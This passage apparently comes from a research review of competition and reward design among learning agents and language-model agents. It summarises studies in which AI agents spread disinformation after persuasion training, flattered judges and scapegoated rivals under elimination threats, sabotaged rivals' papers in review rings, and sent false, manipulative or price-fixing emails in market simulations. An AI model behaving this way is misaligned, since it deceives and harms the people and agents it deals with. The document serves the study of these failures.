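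Instability was useful here because cycling agents spent part of their time away from the crowded shortcut, which made their average trip shorter than in the Nash equilibrium. With updates for every route, the agents settled at the equilibrium and travelled more slowly. A trainer who measured success by the absence of cycles would therefore have chosen the slower outcome.

Carissimo and colleagues also let one agent's learning rate differ from everyone else's. When the others used 0.6, that agent did best with a rate of about 0.01. Slow learning can therefore be an advantage among agents that keep cycling, although Michailidis and colleagues found that fast learners had an advantage when a new route opened.

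### A game in which absolute reward cycles

All these games have a potential function, so they are favourable cases for absolute reward. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a standard counterexample outside this family in 1964. Agents A and B each choose among three options arranged in a circle. A scores 1 if both choose the same option, and B scores 1 if its option is the next one round the circle from A's. Otherwise an agent scores 0.

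Suppose both are on option 1. A has scored, so B moves to option 2 to score instead. A follows to option 2, B moves to option 3, and so on. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose each option a third of the time. Palaiopanos and colleagues cite a proof that multiplicative updates do not reach it.

In three of the nine combinations neither agent scores, so one agent's gain isn't always the other's loss. At the equilibrium, each agent averages one-third of a point, and neither scores in a third of all rounds. While they chase each other, one of them scores in almost every round, so the instability again raises their combined score.

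Absolute reward can be less stable than relative reward, as it is in this game. Under the replicator equation with absolute reward, small disturbances of the equilibrium grow. If each agent's reward is instead its score minus its rival's, the game becomes rock-paper-scissors with different labels, and strategies circle the equilibrium without settling on it or moving farther away.

### Language models that write their own tasks

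Training can also fail because of the data it uses. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied a language model with four billion parameters that wrote short Python programs and then predicted their output. One model played both roles, as task-writer and solver. The experiment varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** It depended either on whether an answer matched the program's true output or on how many of the solver's 16 attempts agreed with it.
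- **The task-writer's reward.** It was 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output that the task-writer had claimed.
- **The filter.** When it was on, a program could enter the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs can't have ambiguous outputs. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the artificial language. The results after training were these:

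| Task-writer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truth | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truth | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

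Training was stable under every reward tested when the filter was on, but no reward prevented collapse on Python without it. Solvers trained on the correct answers failed because the data filled up with programs whose output could vary from run to run, which made the correct answer uninformative. This couldn't happen in the artificial language, and those solvers stayed near their starting accuracy there.

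Solvers rewarded for agreement among their attempts collapsed in both languages. If 12 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, each of the 12 receives 0.75, while a lone correct answer receives about 0.06. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more common until all attempts agree, when the reward reaches its maximum and learning stops.

On Python, a solver of this kind collapsed sooner when the task-writer's reward used the truth. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a task-writer produces cleaner problems, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily. The evidence for this is limited because it comes from two Python runs that both ended near zero. But in the artificial language, the solver paired with the truth-based task-writer finished with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

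A weak filter was hard to detect. When it let through 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test problems like those in training hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 0.65 when the filter let through 20% of the faulty programs, but it was 0.004 at 40%. Relaxing the filter to 5% after 150 steps of strict filtering also lowered accuracy at step 500 from 0.69 to 0.48.

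None of the rewards compares an agent's score with a rival's. The task-writer gains when the solver fails, but both are the same model, unlike the separate teachers and students in PopuLoRA. The agreement reward compares several attempts by one solver. When these solvers collapse, they settle firmly on wrong answers rather than cycling. The experiment therefore can't show whether comparison with peers destabilises training. It found that the supply of tasks can determine the outcome under several different rewards, so a fair test of absolute against relative reward would have to give both groups of agents the same tasks.

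## What competition among language-model agents has shown

Experiments with language models give some evidence that competitive pressure leads to harm, mostly to audiences and trading partners. They give almost no evidence on whether comparison with peers divides agents into classes or keeps their strategies from stabilizing. Of the five main studies from 2025 and 2026, only one used competition to change a model's weights, and none trained the same agents on absolute reward as a control.

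The studies put the comparison in different places. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) put it in the training signal by rewarding messages that beat an alternative. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) put it only in the prompt, the written instructions that a model receives. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) did the same, in a tournament with a live leaderboard. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed agents that competed only through a shared market. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' profits only to decide which agents to copy.

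| Study | Where the comparison enters | Control | Reward gaps between agents | Movement of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Training | The untrained model | None, as there is only one model | Not measured |
| Ma and colleagues | Prompt | Ordinary debate | Not measured | Drift away from the topic |
| Li and colleagues | Shared market | The same models running alone, for profit only | Profits of different models | Change in emails over a year |
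| Sakib and colleagues | Prompt | The same models playing alone | Scores of different models | Trend over rounds, when playing alone |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Choice of agents to copy | Random removal and copying | Not measured | Population averages by round |

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou gave a model a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article and had it write two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, respectively. Twenty simulated people, all played by another language model, read both messages and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message most of them preferred, which made similar messages more likely. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices. El and Zou applied both methods to two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen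 and Llama, and tested them on 1,024 new items per task.

Another language model checked the messages for five problems. The table shows the percentage of messages that had each problem before training and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
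| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

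The paper's abstract pairs two of its best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. The simpler method raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised them by 5.9 points and 14.0%. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts.

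The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of a biography. Problems became more common in 13 of 20 combinations of model, method and type of problem, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience. Misrepresentation and populism rose in every case, but disinformation in elections did not change on average.

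It is unclear how much of the harm came from competition. With the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, though its win rate hardly changed. The rise amounts to only about five more pitches in 1,024, so it may be noise, or fine-tuning may make pitches less accurate whichever messages the program selects. Training on randomly chosen messages would have separated the two explanations.

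In any case, the harm fell on the audience, not on a rival. Both messages came from one model, as in ArenaRL, so no agent could gain by lowering another's score. The task can't distinguish relative from absolute reward either. If x of the 20 people choose a message, its lead over the other is

x − (20 − x) = 2x − 20

so the message with the most votes always has the largest lead. The same is true wherever competitors divide a fixed total. A seller paid for each customer would have the same reason to invent a product feature as a seller paid for beating its rival.

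### Prompts that threaten elimination

Ma and colleagues had four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) debate questions over several rounds. In the competitive version, they told each agent in its prompt that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model rated every answer for flattery, alarmist tone, exaggerated claims about the agent's own work and attacks on opponents. Ma and colleagues combined these ratings into an over-competition score. They also tested a "fair judge", a model that commented on each proposal's correctness, clarity and novelty after every round.

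| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Survival prompt | Survival prompt and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

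The survival prompt had the largest effect on tasks without a correct answer. The fair judge reduced over-competition on every task but halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments discouraged the guesses that hard searches need.

A biased judge, which favoured certain agents whatever they wrote, made flattery much more common but attacks and alarmist language less common. When the agents voted on the worst proposal, over-competition fell, much as it did with the fair judge. But as the rounds went on and agents dropped out, more of the votes involved scapegoating, in which an agent rated an opponent badly to protect itself. Scapegoating harms a rival, but it isn't spite in the strict sense, because the voter gives up nothing.

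The hostility may not have outlasted the debate. Ma and colleagues afterwards asked each model about its opponents, both after telling it that it had won and after telling it that it had lost. The models praised their opponents in more than 90% of cases, except that Gemini did so in 40% when told it had won. Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence about motives, and the experiment did not train the models, so it can't show whether training with relative reward would create a lasting wish to harm.

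The survival prompt also combined a contest with one winner and a threat of removal. Sakib and colleagues tested a similar threat without rivals. In their simulation, an agent picks a meme about a news event and an online community to post it in, and earns points called karma. Some of the memes are harmful; for example, they contain slurs or present invented claims as fact. Three models played the same 33 events under different prompts. An instruction to pursue karma aggressively did not raise the share of harmful choices. A rule that would eliminate an agent if its own karma fell short raised that share from 29.6% to 38.8%, an increase of 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 17). A threat of elimination can therefore increase harmful behaviour without comparison with peers, and it may account for part of the effect in the debates.

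*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) gives more direct evidence of harm to rivals. Fifty language-model agents submitted papers and reviewed one another's work for ten rounds, and the prompt gave reviewers the option to sabotage a rival's paper. Ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five allies. In two settings, ring members running on a DeepSeek model took 75% and 80% of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders, while other reviewers took 12% and 20%. Other reviewers sabotaged at about the same rate when no rings existed, so the increase came from ring membership. A ring that wants as many of its own papers accepted as possible has a reason to sabotage, but the study found more sabotage than that incentive explains. Loyalty to a group may therefore have mattered more than each agent's own standing.

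### Harm when agents earn their own profit

Li and colleagues studied simulations in which agents, usually four, ran vending machines at the same location for a year. Each agent started with $500, set its own prices and could email or trade with the others. Its score was its own profit, with no bonus for beating the others. This is absolute reward in the sense used here, although nobody trained the models on it. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception.

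Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of the 2,583 emails as misaligned because they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. The rates were 11.5% and 10.4% when language models from two other companies classified the emails. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 simulations. About 65% of these emails contained false claims, and about 21% involved collusion, such as a proposal to fix prices.

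Some of the false claims may have been mistakes. Of 218 misaligned emails with an available summary of the agent's reasoning, only 33 had reasoning that confirmed the intent. The summaries leave out part of the reasoning, so the true number could be higher. Agents had the means to check many of their claims. In 73% of the 137 cases where they made false claims about payments, they had read their bank records within the previous simulated day.

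An agent's performance rank did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails. The correlation was −0.07 across 12 models, whose rates ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. Models were ranked by the profit they made when running a business alone, so the result shows that more capable models were no more honest, but not whether agents mislead others more when they fall behind. Li and colleagues tested falling revenue and found no clear effect, but they had suitable data for only 196 emails.

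The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, and 1.65 times as high when at least one of the last five emails from the same agent had been misaligned. Bad conduct may therefore spread from one agent to another without any reward for relative standing, although these are only correlations. The link with low stock was weaker under the other two classifiers.

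Average profit was $1,447 in competition and $3,076 when the same models ran alone. Sharing customers is enough to explain a fall of this size, so it need not reflect the mutual harm that theories of spite predict. In the earlier Cournot example, each of the two profit maximisers earned 16, but a single firm would earn 36.

Pilgrim and colleagues obtained a bad outcome from agents that had no information about the competition. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their prompts, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each earned 100 units per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, errors cost nothing, but each token (a word or piece of a word) an agent wrote cost one unit, so it broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The program removed bankrupt agents and replaced each with a reworded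 copy of a prompt drawn at random from the five most profitable survivors.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal and copying | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed under the token charge because agents that showed less of their working made more mistakes. Nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers, but the mistakes would have harmed people who needed correct ones. Payment and removal depended only on an agent's own results, and no agent could affect another's profit. Agents were ranked against each other only to choose which ones to copy. Copying surviving agents at random instead would show whether that ranking mattered.

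### Gaps between agents

The tournament that Sakib and colleagues ran comes closest to Gros's crowding game. Ten different models each chose a meme and a community at the same time, and they could see one another's karma. Agents that chose the same community each lost 30% of their karma for the round, and agents that chose the same meme each lost 15%. The final scores fell into three groups:

| Agents | Final karma | Harmful choices |
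|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 to 74,309 | 22% to 23% |
| Mistral Large, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B | 50,827 to 54,465 | 29% to 63% |
| Gemma3-12B, Gemma3-27B | 32,465 to 39,939 | 88% to 92% |

These groups look like an upper, a middle and a lower class, but they are not evidence for Gros's prediction, which concerns identical agents. The agents here were different models that already behaved differently before the tournament. A tournament among ten copies of one model would be a better test.

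The three least harmful agents finished highest, largely because of the scoring rule. In the right community, a popular harmless meme with a base value of b earned 6b. A harmful one earned 6b with 70% probability and lost 4b otherwise, for an average of 3b. The agents' prompt included the 30% risk of removal but not these rewards. Sakib and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between avoiding harmful memes and earning karma, but the correlation in the final standings is about 0.88. The tournament therefore shows that competition need not reward harm if the rules give harmful memes a lower average score, but not that seeing a leaderboard makes agents behave better.

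Averaged across the ten models, the published rate of harmful choices was 42.9% when they played alone without survival pressure and 46.3% in the tournament, which gives a rough estimate of the leaderboard's effect. The three eventual leaders made harmful choices less often in the tournament and six of the other seven made them more often, which widened the range from 26–79% to 22–92%. Competition may exaggerate existing differences between models, but the tournament also added the crowding penalties. Chance could also explain much of the change, because most agents' tournament rates appear to be based on only 24 choices each.

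Gros's envy term makes agents vary their choices when they fall behind. Sakib and colleagues did not test this, but they found that agents made harmful choices at almost the same rate above the median karma (37.2%) as below it (37.8%). These figures are hard to reconcile with the final standings, in which the average rate is 46.3%.

Copying reduced the differences between agents in the market that Pilgrim and colleagues simulated. Under the token charge, all the final agents descended from a single original agent in eight of ten runs. On average, the most successful family made up 93% of the final population, compared with 32% under random removal. This fits the earlier argument that a trainer who keeps copying the best agents prevents a lasting lower class. But Pilgrim and colleagues did not report how much the agents' profits differed, and their market had no crowding to make copies diverge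 again.

### Whether strategies keep moving

In the vending simulations, the odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days, or roughly three-quarters over the year. The decline also appeared within individual agents, so the bankruptcy of the worst offenders can't fully explain it. This looks more like settling than cycling, but it describes only one aspect of the agents' conduct. Prices would be a better place to look for the cycles that theory predicts, but Li and colleagues did not analyse how prices moved.

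Sakib and colleagues found no steady rise or fall in harmful choices when agents played alone. They fitted a straight line to each agent's choices, which would detect gradual change but could miss a cycle that returns to its starting point. In the tournament, agents chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% after a round without one. This difference doesn't show that penalties changed any agent's behavior, because models that often choose harmful memes also have more of them removed.

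Ma and colleagues measured whether answers in the debates drifted off topic. With four agents, the survival prompt raised the share of cases with significant drift from 14.7% to 80.7% for persuasive essays, but lowered it from 25.4% to 17.5% for research proposals. Such drift shows that a discussion has lost focus, but not that agents are cycling through strategies in response to one another. The rising and falling success rates in PopuLoRA, whose students learned from an absolute reward, remain better evidence of continued movement among language-model agents.

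### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared training the same language-model agents on relative reward with training them on absolute reward. Training on relative reward alone is common, but it often uses win-or-lose games, such as the conversational games in *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which have no absolute-reward version for comparison.

A direct test needs a task in which agents don't divide a fixed total. The vending market would work, because a price war lowers everyone's profit and higher prices can raise it. An experimenter could train copies of one model there, rewarding some groups for profit and others for their lead over the average, and record each agent's profit and prices throughout. Using copies would remove the differences between models that make the tournament's three groups hard to interpret.

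To run the test of lasting spite suggested earlier, the experimenter could then give both groups a task from *neuralFOMO*. A model picks one of four ways to divide points between itself and a peer, then can revise its choice after learning whether it is ahead or behind. In one version, the options that give the model more points also widen the gap, so choosing a smaller gap means giving up points.
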